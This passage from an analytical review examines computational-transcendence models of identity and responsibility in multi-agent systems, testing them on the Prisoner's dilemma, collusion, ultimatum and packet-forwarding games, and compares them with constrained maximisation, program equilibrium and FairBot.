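Srinivasa and Deshmukh contrast this with the usual practice in machine ethics of adding constraints, rewards and penalties to an agent that otherwise pursues its own objective. They doubt that such an agent will behave well where no constraint or penalty applies. Gaps in contracts raise the same worry. They also distinguish identification from "rational association", which lasts only as long as it benefits the agent. Two players who cooperate under grim trigger have a rational association, which ends if δ drops below the threshold.

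Deshmukh and Srinivasa go further and present transcendence as a fourth approach to ethics, alongside judging acts by their consequences, by rules, or by the virtues they express. That seems too strong. An agent with γ = 1 and everybody in its identity set maximises the average payoff, which is a standard form of utilitarianism and so falls under the first approach. With γ between 0 and 1, the agent is still a utilitarian, but it gives some payoffs more weight than others. The new part is the account of how an agent comes to favour some over others, and by how much.

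Srinivasa and Deshmukh use "altruism" to mean sacrificing one's own good for others. They object that an altruist in the Prisoner's dilemma would also be attracted to being exploited, because that gives the partner 10, the highest payoff available. They add that surgeons or pilots who give up sleep to serve more people put those people at risk. A transcended agent (their term for one with γ above 0) never prefers being exploited to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's dilemma, because it would have to count the partner's payoff one and a half times as much as its own, and the weight can't exceed 1.

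The difference may not show in a single round, though. An agent that cares only about its partner cooperates whatever the partner does, and so does a transcended agent with γ = 1. An experimenter could tell them apart only by letting each agent influence its partner's move.

### The Prisoner's dilemma in one round

If the partner is at distance 1, its payoff counts with weight γ. With the standard payoffs of 10, 6, 1 and 0, the agent's utilities are as follows.

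| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6 | 10γ/(1 + γ) |
| **Defect** | 10/(1 + γ) | 1 |

Deshmukh and Srinivasa assume that the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. An agent with γ = 0 then expects 3 from cooperating and 5.5 from defecting. Multiplying both expected utilities by 2(1 + γ) gives 6 + 16γ for cooperating and 11 + γ for defecting, so cooperating is better once γ exceeds 1/3. At γ = 1/3, the agent gives three quarters of the weight to its own payoff and one quarter to its partner's. At γ = 1, its expected utility is 5.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, the reverse of the values at γ = 0.

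The result depends heavily on the assumption of even odds, which nothing in the game justifies. A partner that reasons in the same way will usually settle on one action, and an agent that knows anything about its partner should use that knowledge. Without the assumption, there are two conditions.

1. If the partner will defect, cooperating is better when 10γ > 1 + γ, which means γ > 1/9.
2. If the partner will cooperate, cooperating is better when 6 + 6γ > 10, which means γ > 2/3.

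The first threshold is lower because cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by only 1 and raises the partner's by 9, whereas cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 4 and raises the partner's by 6.

| γ of both agents | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Equilibrium in definite choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
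| Between 1/9 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

Between 1/9 and 2/3, each agent prefers the opposite of what the other does. There are two lopsided equilibria, with payoffs of 10 and 0, and the model doesn't settle which agent gets the 10. Two agents with γ = 1/2 that both assume even odds will both cooperate and receive 6 each. But either of them, had it known that the other would cooperate, would have defected for a utility of 6.67. (An agent could avoid this by considering what would happen if its partner acted as it does, which is roughly the idea behind a model called homo moralis, but a transcended agent takes its partner's move as given.)

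There is also an equilibrium in which both agents randomise, cooperating with probability (9γ − 1)/(3 + 3γ). This probability rises from 0 at γ = 1/9 to 1 at γ = 2/3. Even in this equilibrium, the assumption of even odds is correct only at an elasticity of γ = 1/3, where an agent making that assumption is indifferent between its two actions.

The problem is worse with a selfish partner, which always defects. Any agent with γ above 1/9 then maximises its own utility by cooperating, even though it receives nothing. As γ rises from zero, an agent therefore becomes exploitable long before it reliably cooperates with a partner who cooperates. A designer who adds a little concern for others to encourage cooperation may only make the agent easier to exploit.

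This order depends on the payoffs. In general, the threshold against a defector is (P − S)/(T − P), and the threshold against a cooperator is (T − R)/(R − S). The first is lower whenever T + S is greater than R + P, as it is here (10 against 7). If P were 5 instead of 1, the thresholds would be 1 and 2/3, and an agent with γ between 2/3 and 1 would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Two such agents could end up in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

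The expression (T − R)/(R − S) is also the lower limit on δ for tit for tat. The two limits match because a player who defects on a cooperator gains T − R in both cases. Under tit for tat, the defector itself loses R − S in the next round, while a transcended agent counts its partner's immediate loss of R − S as partly its own. The prosocial agents of Huang and colleagues needed λ of at least 2 to cooperate with a cooperator. At λ = 2, the partner's payoff again has two thirds of the weight of their own.

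Greater distance raises the required elasticity. At distance 2, the partner's weight is γ squared, so the thresholds rise to 1/3 against a defector and about 0.82 against a cooperator.

### An exploited agent with a utility of 5

Suppose an agent with γ = 1 cooperates with a selfish partner, who defects. The agent gets 0 and the partner gets 10. The agent's utility is the average of the two payoffs, which is 5. If it had defected, both players would have received 1 and its utility would have been 1, so by its own measure it did better by cooperating. Deshmukh and Srinivasa write that such an agent "feels" gratified by the other's success even at its own expense.

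This is the egoism that Sen saw in sympathy. The agent has given up payoff without giving up utility, as Binmore would expect of any rational agent. But its utility is then a poor measure of how well it is doing. Being exploited gives the agent a utility of 5, nearly as much as the 6 it gets from mutual cooperation, although the Nash product of the payoffs falls from 36 to 0. An experimenter has to record payoffs separately, because the exploitation will not show up as a failure in the agent's utility.

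Deshmukh and Srinivasa accept that cooperation emerges only if the partner identifies with the agent too. They suggest that the designer of an engineered system could require a minimum elasticity from every agent, something human societies find hard to do. That would work in a network with a single owner, but less well where anyone can add their own agent. In their network simulations, agents also learn to increase their distance from neighbours who give them little.

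A transcended agent has to know its partner's payoffs as well as its own, whereas the ordinary argument for defection requires only its own. The partner may have a reason to lie about them. If the partner convinced the agent that mutual cooperation was worth 8 to it instead of 6, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Peacock argues that sympathy in Sen's strict sense requires knowledge of the other's welfare, so pleasure at an imagined gain wouldn't qualify, but a deceived agent acts the same way whether or not its concern qualifies as sympathy.

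### The three-player collusion game

Deshmukh and Srinivasa apply the same model to their three-player game, in which each player chooses H or T. One player's payoffs depend on what the other two do.

| | Both others choose H | One other chooses T | Both others choose T |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose H** | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| **Choose T** | 1 | 10 | 0 |

They again treat every combination of the others' choices as equally likely. The middle column covers two of the four combinations, so H has an expected payoff of (6 + 6 + 6 + 2)/4 = 5, and T has (1 + 10 + 10 + 0)/4 = 5.25. An agent with γ = 0 therefore slightly prefers T. If all three agents have γ = 0 and reason this way, they all choose T and get nothing.

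The preference for T is also sensitive to how likely the others are to choose it. If they choose independently, T is better only when each of them chooses it with a probability between about 44 and 76 percent. At 40 percent, H yields 5.36 and T yields 5.16.

The middle column shows that H is not dominant. Universal H is a Nash equilibrium, and so is each outcome in which two players choose T. The victim can't improve matters by switching to T, since its own payoff would drop from 2 to 0.

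The case for calling H responsible depends on the Nash product, which is slightly higher for H (216) than for collusion (200), because the sum of payoffs is higher for collusion. If each colluder received more than about 10.4 instead of 10, the product would also be higher for collusion, although the victim would still get only 2.

### Identifying with the group or the world

In this game an agent identifies with collections of players instead of individuals. Its group consists of the players who make the same choice as it does, and the world consists of all three players. The figures Deshmukh and Srinivasa report are consistent with treating the payoff of a group, or of the world, as the sum of its members' payoffs, including the agent's own. The agent's utility is again a weighted average, this time of its own payoff, the group's and the world's. Setting a distance to infinity removes the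 corresponding payoff from the average.

With every combination equally likely, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Own | Group | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose H** | 5 | 11 | 16.5 |
| **Choose T** | 5.25 | 10.25 | 14.25 |

H does better for the group and much better for the world. An agent that identifies only with the world, at distance 1, prefers H when γ exceeds 1/9. If it identifies only with its group, γ must exceed 1/3. An agent that identifies with both, one at distance 1 and the other at distance 2, starts to prefer H at a γ of about 0.11 if the world is nearer and 0.21 if the group is nearer.

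Deshmukh and Srinivasa conclude from their curves that an agent's attachment to its community makes no difference as long as the world is in its identity set. At γ = 1, H does lead T by about 10.8 to 9.9 whether the community or the world is nearer, but only because distance has no effect on any weight in the formula when γ is 1. For a less elastic agent, it matters which of the two is nearer.

The even odds matter more here than in the Prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent that identifies with the world learns that exactly one other player has chosen T. It gets 6 and the world gets 13 if it stays with H, while it gets 10 and the world gets 22 if it joins, so joining is better at every value of γ. Joining raises the agent's payoff by 4 and the lone player's from 1 to 10, and lowers the third player's by 4, so concern for everybody strengthens the case for collusion. Joining is also better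 for an agent that identifies with its group, because the group's payoff is 20 if it joins and 12 if it doesn't.

All three collusive outcomes therefore remain equilibria however elastic the agents are. When every player has γ = 1 and identifies with the world at distance 1, each colluder has a utility of 16, compared with 12 if everybody chooses H. The victim's utility is 12 in both cases, so the victim is indifferent between being cheated and being treated equally. Deshmukh and Srinivasa show that transcendence makes H the better choice for an agent that can't predict the others. This doesn't remedy collusion, because colluders can normally predict each other.

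Part of the problem is that the agents maximise a weighted sum, while Deshmukh and Srinivasa judge the outcomes by a product. But giving the agents the Nash product to maximise wouldn't remove the collusive equilibria. An agent that joins a lone T player raises the product from 36 to 200. The product would rise to 216 if both colluders returned to H together, but it would fall back to 36 if only one did.

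The victim in this game is a player, so an agent that identifies with the world automatically counts the victim's payoff. In the two-seller market, a "world" made up of the players would leave out the buyers. The model lets a designer add buyers to a seller's identity set, but the designer has to think of doing so and decide how distant from the seller they should be.

### Dividing a fixed amount

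The weighted sum causes a more obvious problem when there is a fixed amount to share. *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (Chhabra, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2024) tests transcended agents in a game where one player, the allocator, proposes how to divide a resource worth 1. Both players get the proposed shares if the recipient accepts, and nothing if the recipient refuses. People most often offer about half, and refuse offers of 20 percent or less about half the time.

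An allocator who keeps x has a utility of (x + γ^d(1 − x))/(1 + γ^d). If γ is below 1 and the recipient is at any distance above zero, keeping more adds more to the allocator's utility than the recipient's loss takes away, so the allocator keeps everything. At γ = 1 it has no preference among the possible divisions. The recipient accepts any offer because it values the allocator's share too. A recipient with γ = 1/2 at distance 1 that is offered nothing still has a utility of 1/3 from accepting and 0 from refusing. Chhabra and colleagues conclude that identification can make unequal divisions worse, and that responsibility and fairness are different.

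Chhabra and colleagues' remedy is a fairness threshold, a share below which an agent regards an allocation as unfair. The agent compares each player's share with the threshold, counting a shortfall more heavily than an excess of the same size, and combines the two results using the same weights as before. With both the threshold and γ at 1/2, recipients refuse anything less than half at every distance plotted. Allocators share more with recipients they regard as closer.

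The threshold produces fairer divisions, but it weakens the original claim that moral conduct can follow from self-interest once the self is large enough. Although Chhabra and colleagues describe fairness as innate to the agent, the designer has to supply it as a second standard, because identification alone gave the allocator no reason to share.

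## How such agents fare in networks and repeated play

The thresholds above apply to agents that meet once and have to guess what their partners will do. In a network, agents meet the same neighbours repeatedly and can learn how far to identify with each of them. Deshmukh and Srinivasa simulate this with agents that forward each other's messages for no material reward.

### Forwarding other agents' packets

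The network has 100 agents, with links between randomly chosen pairs. In each period, called an epoch, agents send 200 packets of data. Every packet travels from a source to a destination through an intermediary, which either forwards it or drops it. If the intermediary forwards the packet, the source gains 10 and the intermediary loses about 1. If the intermediary drops it, the source loses 10 and the intermediary loses nothing. A selfish intermediary therefore does best by dropping everything, but if all agents do that, no packet arrives.

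A transcended intermediary counts the source's gain or loss as partly its own, with the usual weight of γ^d. Deshmukh and Srinivasa call this part of its utility "virtual" because the agent never receives it. Forwarding a packet instead of dropping it raises the source's payoff by 20 and lowers the intermediary's by 1, so forwarding has the higher utility once the weight exceeds 1/20. The packet network is therefore a much easier test of concern for others than the standard Prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating with a cooperator requires a weight of 2/3.

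The agents don't always choose the option with the higher utility. A formula turns the two utilities into probabilities, so they are more likely to choose an option when its advantage is larger. At distance 1 and a cost of exactly 1, the formula gives the following.

| γ | Chance of forwarding |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 98% |

In the simulations, too, agents drop more packets than they forward when γ is 0, and the share they forward rises steeply to 100 percent as γ increases. The 27 percent forwarded in the top row comes from randomness in the agents' choices, since an agent with γ = 0 has no concern for the source.

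The cost of forwarding also varies a little with an agent's history. It falls if the agent has so far gained more utility than it has incurred in costs, and rises if its costs have exceeded its utility. An agent whose own packets usually get through therefore has a lower cost of forwarding other agents' packets, which is a mild form of reciprocity.

### Learning whom to identify with, and how much

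All distances start at 1. After each epoch, an agent compares each neighbour's share of the agent's utility gains with that neighbour's share of the agent's costs. It then moves closer to the neighbour, or further away, by 0.01 times the difference. If every neighbour has brought it positive utility, these changes add up to zero, so the agent can move closer to some neighbours only by moving away from others.

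In a further set of runs, the agents also adjust their elasticity, γ. Once the distances have settled, each agent compares the net utility it has received from its neighbours with the net utility they have received from it. An S-shaped function converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the agent adds a small multiple of that number to γ. Agents that start with a low γ end up at about 0.6 on average, with wide variation between them. Agents that start with a higher γ end up with a higher average and vary less.

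Deshmukh and Srinivasa conclude that the designer no longer needs to find the best elasticity, because the agents discover it. Forwarding did reach almost 100 percent from every starting value. But under the published rule an agent never adds a negative number to γ, so bad treatment can slow the rise in γ but can't reverse it. The final value also depends on the starting value, which would be unexpected if the agents were finding an optimum. And 0.6 is well above what forwarding requires, since 0.3 is enough for 98 percent forwarding at the base cost.

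### Selfish agents in the best positions

Deshmukh and Srinivasa then make 20 percent of the agents selfish and give them the positions with the most links. The other agents keep a fixed γ and can adjust only their distances. The network still forwards more packets than it drops, and the proportions change little. Total utility is lower, and the selfish agents earn more materially than the others because they send packets without forwarding any. The others have higher utility than the selfish agents only when their virtual utility is included.

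In a simplified version, each agent sends one packet, at a cost of 1, and handles one packet for another agent. Selfish agents drop the packet they handle, and the others, with γ = 0.8 and distance 1, forward theirs.

| Share of selfish agents | Material payoff, selfish | Material payoff, cooperative | Cooperative, with virtual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 8 | 16 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 50% | −1 | −2 | 6 |

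When Deshmukh and Srinivasa raise the share of selfish agents at γ = 0.8, utility also falls for both kinds of agent. They read this as a disincentive for selfish agents to multiply. That would be true if the selfish agents decided as a group, but they face a Prisoner's dilemma with more players, in which an individual that turns selfish saves the forwarding cost of 1 whatever the others do.

Deshmukh and Srinivasa call a network resilient if a few selfish agents can't exploit it so badly that the others lose their rational incentive to cooperate. The network meets this definition, but agents with a high γ make it easy to meet, because most of their incentive is virtual and exploiters can't take that away. In the simplified network, cooperative agents suffer a material loss from taking part once more than 40 percent of agents are selfish, but their utility stays positive until that share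 reaches 80 percent.

Cooperative agents are supposed to be protected by their distance from selfish neighbours. At every elasticity tested, they do end up further from selfish neighbours than from each other, but Deshmukh and Srinivasa concede that this has little effect on what the selfish agents earn. An agent with γ = 0.8 prefers to drop a neighbour's packets only if the neighbour is more than 13 away, and at γ = 1 distance makes no difference. Distances start at 1 and can't change by more than 0.01 per epoch, so passing 13 would take over 1,200 epochs.

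"Tolerated exploitation" therefore seems the more accurate description. Tolerating it isn't necessarily a mistake, because each packet forwarded for a selfish agent still adds 19 to the total payoff. The danger is that others will copy the selfish agents. Binmore expects people to copy knaves who prosper, and an owner choosing an agent for this network would earn more with a selfish one. The simulations don't test whether cooperation would survive such copying, because they fix the number of selfish agents in each run.

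Deshmukh and Srinivasa also vary the share of selfish agents and the elasticity together, and send 5,000 test packets for each combination. Averaged over all combinations, forwarded packets exceed dropped ones by 58.68 percent of the total when agents adjust only their distances, and by 67.77 percent when they adjust elasticity too. The share of packets forwarded therefore rises from about 79 to 84 percent. Both figures depend on which combinations went into the average. Since the elasticity rule can only raise γ, the improvement may come only from higher values of γ.

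### The comparison with reciprocity

Deshmukh and Srinivasa report that transcendence outperforms reciprocity. In their version of reciprocity, each agent starts with a random probability of forwarding, estimates how often its neighbours forward, and adjusts its own rate to match. The network's forwarding rate settles at about 50 percent. Transcended agents forward less than this when the elasticity γ is low, but soon forward more as γ rises.

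The 50 percent follows almost directly from the starting rates. Agents that copy the average behaviour around them don't tend towards either forwarding or dropping packets, so the network stays near its initial average, which is one half for rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If the rates had started at around 90 percent, the network would probably have stayed there. Chhabra, Sama and colleagues use much the same rule in *Evaluating Computational Models of Ethics for Autonomous Decision Making*, for an agent they call "deontic" after Kant's principle of acting only on rules that could become universal laws. Their agent forwards at a preset rate for a while and then moves towards the rate at which others have forwarded its own packets.

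This kind of imitation lacks the initial cooperation that made tit for tat successful. A network of agents that forwarded every packet until someone dropped one of theirs would forward everything, as long as nobody made a mistake. These agents would also withhold service from those that never forward, whereas transcended agents hardly do so. But with 200 packets an epoch among 100 agents, each agent handles about two, so a given pair may seldom get the chance to reciprocate. Reciprocity would probably need some way to share reputations.

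### Adding trust

*The Triad of Identity, Trust and Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to agents that deal with strangers. As before, an agent identifies with its direct neighbours and adjusts its distance from them according to how they treat it. It estimates its distance from any other agent along the shortest chain of links between them, so it learns a stranger's reputation through its neighbours. If no chain exists, the distance is infinite and the agent gives the stranger's payoff no weight.

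For a chain of n links, the estimated distance is the product of the distances along it, raised to the power 1/(αn), where α is a scaling constant. With α = 1 this is the geometric mean. If A is at distance 2 from B, and B is at distance 8 from C, A's estimated distance from C is 4. A therefore places C nearer than B does, although A's estimate relies on B's opinion. If every link has length 1, a stranger ten links away is estimated to be as close as a neighbour. The estimate also leaves out A's own dealings with C, even though every agent in the simulation plays every other.

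In the simulation, 25 agents play the repeated Prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. They play 100 rounds, adjust their distances until the distances settle, and play 100 more. Deshmukh and colleagues repeat this with ten random seeds and compare the results with two baselines, one in which every agent chooses at random and one in which every agent plays tit for tat but makes a random move 10 percent of the time. With transcended agents, almost 60 percent of games end in mutual cooperation, and rewards are higher than in either baseline. The two baselines produce similar mixtures of outcomes.

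Tit for tat does so badly here because of the added noise, which also made it lose the lead in the replays of Axelrod's tournament. Deshmukh and colleagues note that without noise, agents that all play tit for tat would cooperate in every round. With noise, both players in a pair cooperate in only a quarter of rounds in the long run, the same as if they tossed coins. If they start by cooperating, the average over 100 rounds is about 31 percent. A more forgiving version that overlooked a third of its partner's defections would reach 77 percent in the long run with the same noise. The experiment therefore doesn't show that identity and trust work better than reciprocity.

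Deshmukh and colleagues also draw the agents' elasticities at random from three ranges.

| Elasticity | Average reward per agent | Games ending in mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.35 | 18,031 | 22% |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 26,125 | 64% |
| 0.65 to 0.95 | 27,803 | 83% |

In the lowest range, agents reach mutual cooperation slightly less often than they would if they chose by coin toss. In the middle range, they earn 94 percent as much as in the highest, which Deshmukh and colleagues count as good performance. But the average reward doesn't show how a pair divides its points. When one agent exploits the other, they still earn 10 points in total, not much less than the 12 from mutual cooperation. The highest range lies almost entirely above 2/3, the value at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium in a single round at distance 1.

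The shape of the network seems to matter less than the paper suggests. Deshmukh and colleagues compare a random network with a "small-world" network, in which an agent's neighbours tend to know each other, and a network with a few highly connected hubs. They describe rewards as fairly even in the random network but concentrated in a few agents in the other two. The Nash products of the normalised rewards are 3.06, 2.98 and 2.64 respectively (all times 10 to the power −18). Each is a product of 25 numbers, so small differences accumulate. The geometric mean reward implied by these figures is only about 0.6 percent lower with hubs than in the random network, which is hard to reconcile with a few agents earning a lot and many earning very little.

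The paper also says that its approach can limit exploitation, but none of the experiments includes a group of purely selfish agents. The distance rule may offer little protection against them. Deshmukh and colleagues ignore costs, which they treat as negligible. If that means removing the cost term from the rule, the rest is always positive, so agents would move closer even to a neighbour that always defects. The paper discusses cyber attackers, supply chains and climate agreements as possible uses but does not simulate them.

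### Supply chains, traffic lights and buses

*Modeling Application Scenarios for Responsible Autonomy using Computational Transcendence* (Deshmukh, Adivi and Srinivasa, 2023) applies the original model to a simulated supply chain. An intermediary can ship its current orders at once, at a high cost, or wait for more orders to share the shipment, which delays the sellers' goods. A selfish intermediary ships only when storing the orders costs more than shipping them. A transcended one ships sooner as γ rises, which reduces the average delay and raises total utility, but also raises total cost. As in the packet network, the intermediary acts at its own expense to benefit others.

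The same paper simulates traffic lights at four intersections. Ordinary lights give priority to the lane with the longest queue or the longest wait, while transcended lights also take account of traffic arriving from neighbouring intersections. The transcended lights produce the shortest average waiting time and the highest average speed, though the paper does not give the size of either gain. It is also unclear how much identification contributes, because the simulation does not require a light to forgo a more profitable option. The transcended lights also use information about their neighbours that the ordinary lights do not, so a conventional controller with the same information might do equally well.

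In *Social Identities and Responsible Agency* (Sama, Deshmukh and Srinivasa, 2024), 500 agents chose between a bus and a taxi while identifying with abstract notions instead of other agents. Each notion is a set of weights on cost, time, congestion and carbon footprint. For example, "frugalism" puts 60 percent of its weight on cost, and "idealism" puts 70 percent on carbon. Frugalism was a strong indicator of what the agents chose, but idealism was a weak one. Identifying with a good cause may therefore change behaviour less than its weights suggest.

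## The view that a self-interested agent can commit itself to cooperate

An agent that values its partner highly enough will cooperate in a single round even if the partner always defects. Some philosophers and computer scientists prefer to assume an agent that has no concern for others but is disposed to cooperate with those who will cooperate in return. If other agents can recognise this disposition, the agent benefits from having it, because they will cooperate with agents that have it and defect against everyone else. On this account, cooperation doesn't depend on fines or on retaliation in later rounds.

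### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier developed this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) in answer to Hobbes's "Foole", who asks why anyone should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit them more. Gauthier compares two kinds of self-interested agent. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that benefits it most, so it defects in a single-round Prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates if it expects its partner to do the same and the outcome to be fair, and otherwise it defects.

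Which of them does better depends on how well agents can read each other. Gauthier calls a player transparent if others can see its intentions completely. Nobody thinks people are like that, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they often predict each other well enough to count as "translucent", and that firms and countries, which may have to deliberate in public, may be easier to read. The argument uses three quantities:

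- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and cooperates with it.

Gauthier scales the payoffs so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. Dividing the standard payoffs by ten gives 1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.

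1. Mutual defection gives every agent 0.1, so that is the starting point for both kinds.
2. A constrained maximiser gains 0.5 when it cooperates with another, which happens with probability rp. It loses 0.1 when a straightforward maximiser exploits it, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. It can expect 0.1 + 0.5rp − 0.1(1 − r)q.
3. A straightforward maximiser gains 0.9 when it exploits a constrained one, which happens with probability rq. It can expect 0.1 + 0.9rq.
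4. The constrained maximiser therefore does better if 0.5rp > 0.9rq + 0.1(1 − r)q. Dividing by 0.5rq gives **p/q > 1.6 + 0.2/r**.

If half the population is constrained, p must be more than twice q for constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward ones. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.3, constrained maximisers expect 0.285 and straightforward ones 0.235. If p falls to 0.6, both expect 0.235. Constrained maximisers need much better judgement when they are rare. If they make up a tenth of the population, p must be more than 3.6 times q, and if they make up a hundredth, more than 21.6 times. But if q is zero, they do better however few they are, provided they sometimes meet and recognise each other.

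Both p and q depend on how accurately a constrained maximiser judges its partners. Suppose it judges each partner correctly with probability a, independently of what the partner concludes. Then p is a² and q is 1 − a, and with r at one half the inequality requires a to be above about 0.73. The inequality leaves out cases where only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other, and the one that fails to do so exploits its partner by accident. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines Gauthier's argument to allow for these cases. With these payoffs, counting them lowers the required accuracy to about 0.62, because the two agents then receive a total of 1, compared with 0.2 if both defect.

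### Dispositions written as programs

"Cooperate if the other would cooperate" is an incomplete instruction, because if both players follow it, each one's move depends on the other's, and it isn't clear that either will ever move. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) set out to make such dispositions precise by writing them as computer programs and entering them in a tournament of games, including the Prisoner's dilemma. The programs could read and run one another, so carelessly written ones could get stuck in endless loops, for example when one tried to copy its opponent's move while the other tried to do the opposite. Danielson found workable approximations of two conditional dispositions, constrained maximisation and what he called reciprocal cooperation.

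The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how these two fare against each other and against programs that ignore their opponent. With the standard payoffs, the program in each row scores as follows.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
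| **Constrained maximiser** | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 10 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the others in every column. It cooperates only if its partner's cooperation depends on its own. An unconditional cooperator will cooperate anyway, so the reciprocal cooperator defects against it and gains an extra 4 points. If each program met all four kinds once, the reciprocal cooperator would total 23 points, the constrained maximiser 19, the defector 13 and the unconditional cooperator 12. Without any unconditional cooperators, the reciprocal cooperator and the constrained maximiser would tie.

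Danielson follows his chapter on reciprocal cooperation with one entitled "A moral monster?" The best program in the table fails the test of responsible behaviour when it meets the unconditional cooperator, because it exploits that program and so lowers both the sum of payoffs and the Nash product. It would also exploit a transcended agent whose elasticity is above 2/3 and whose partner is at distance 1, since that agent cooperates whatever its partner does.

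This harshness has some merit, though. In a population of constrained maximisers, unconditional cooperators do as well as everyone else, so nothing stops them from becoming common. A defector that then arrives gets 10 from each unconditional cooperator it meets. Reciprocal cooperators would have kept the number of unconditional cooperators down.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave this kind of contest a formal solution, which he called program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses its player's move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one, which makes it a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs instead of moves.

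The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces it through Tennenholtz and others to a 1984 paper by McAfee. If both players submit this program, each gets 6. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of a single-round game between players who care only about their own payoffs.

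The program recognises only exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a tiny, irrelevant difference between the two programs, such as an added comment, makes it defect. Two designers with the same intentions would almost certainly write different code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

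Letting players read each other's code also doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each proved a folk theorem for games between programs, much like the one for repeated games.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues replace the search for identical code with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, although this looks circular because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. He used Löb's theorem, a result in logic that applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X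 itself.

1. Let X be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy.
2. FairBot's code implies that if X is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes X true.
3. The formal system can prove that implication simply by following the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove X. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates without a proof that its opponent will too, so it can't be exploited as long as its proof system proves only true statements. It also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. An actual program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but two copies of FairBot that check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked results of this kind by computer in *Formalization,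 Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

Another program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Although this rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's, two copies of the program defect against each other, because the same argument now lets each prove that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open question by showing that when this program meets the length-limited FairBot, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

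Like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste. They prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. In their example, a person with a cold is in a Prisoner's dilemma with the virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would feel obliged to infect friends in return. The example is a good reason not to treat everything that behaves predictably as a partner. But a virus's payoff presumably doesn't count towards collective welfare, so the example doesn't justify exploiting an agent whose payoff does.

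### Cooperating on the strength of a simulation

A program could also run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's solution, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, cooperates straight away with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these bots meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates straight away, and every level above it copies that move. With ε at 0.05, the chain has 20 levels on average.

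This program occasionally cooperates with defectors. In the standard payoffs, an unconditional defector averages 1 + 9ε against it, or 1.45 when ε is 0.05, compared with the 6 it could have had by cooperating. A large enough ε makes exploitation worthwhile. A program that always defects averages more than 6 once ε exceeds 5/9, and one that defects only some of the time can do so once ε exceeds 1/3.

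Oesterheld proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, with a relative of FairBot that looks for a weaker kind of proof, and with a PrudentBot adjusted to tolerate a little randomness. The program that recognises only exact copies cooperates with none of them. Designers therefore needn't agree on a method, which makes the scheme more plausible for agents from different makers. They must all still let others read their agents' code.

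### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational players could cooperate without inspecting each other. If two players are equally rational and face the same problem, they should reach the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and a player who sees this should cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality. According to Barasz and colleagues, Rapoport, who later submitted tit for tat to Axelrod's tournament, had made a similar argument in the 1960s.

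The players don't have to be perfectly alike. Suppose an agent believes there is a probability s that its partner will make the same choice. It then expects a payoff of 6s if it cooperates and 10 − 9s if it defects, so cooperating looks better when s is above 2/3.

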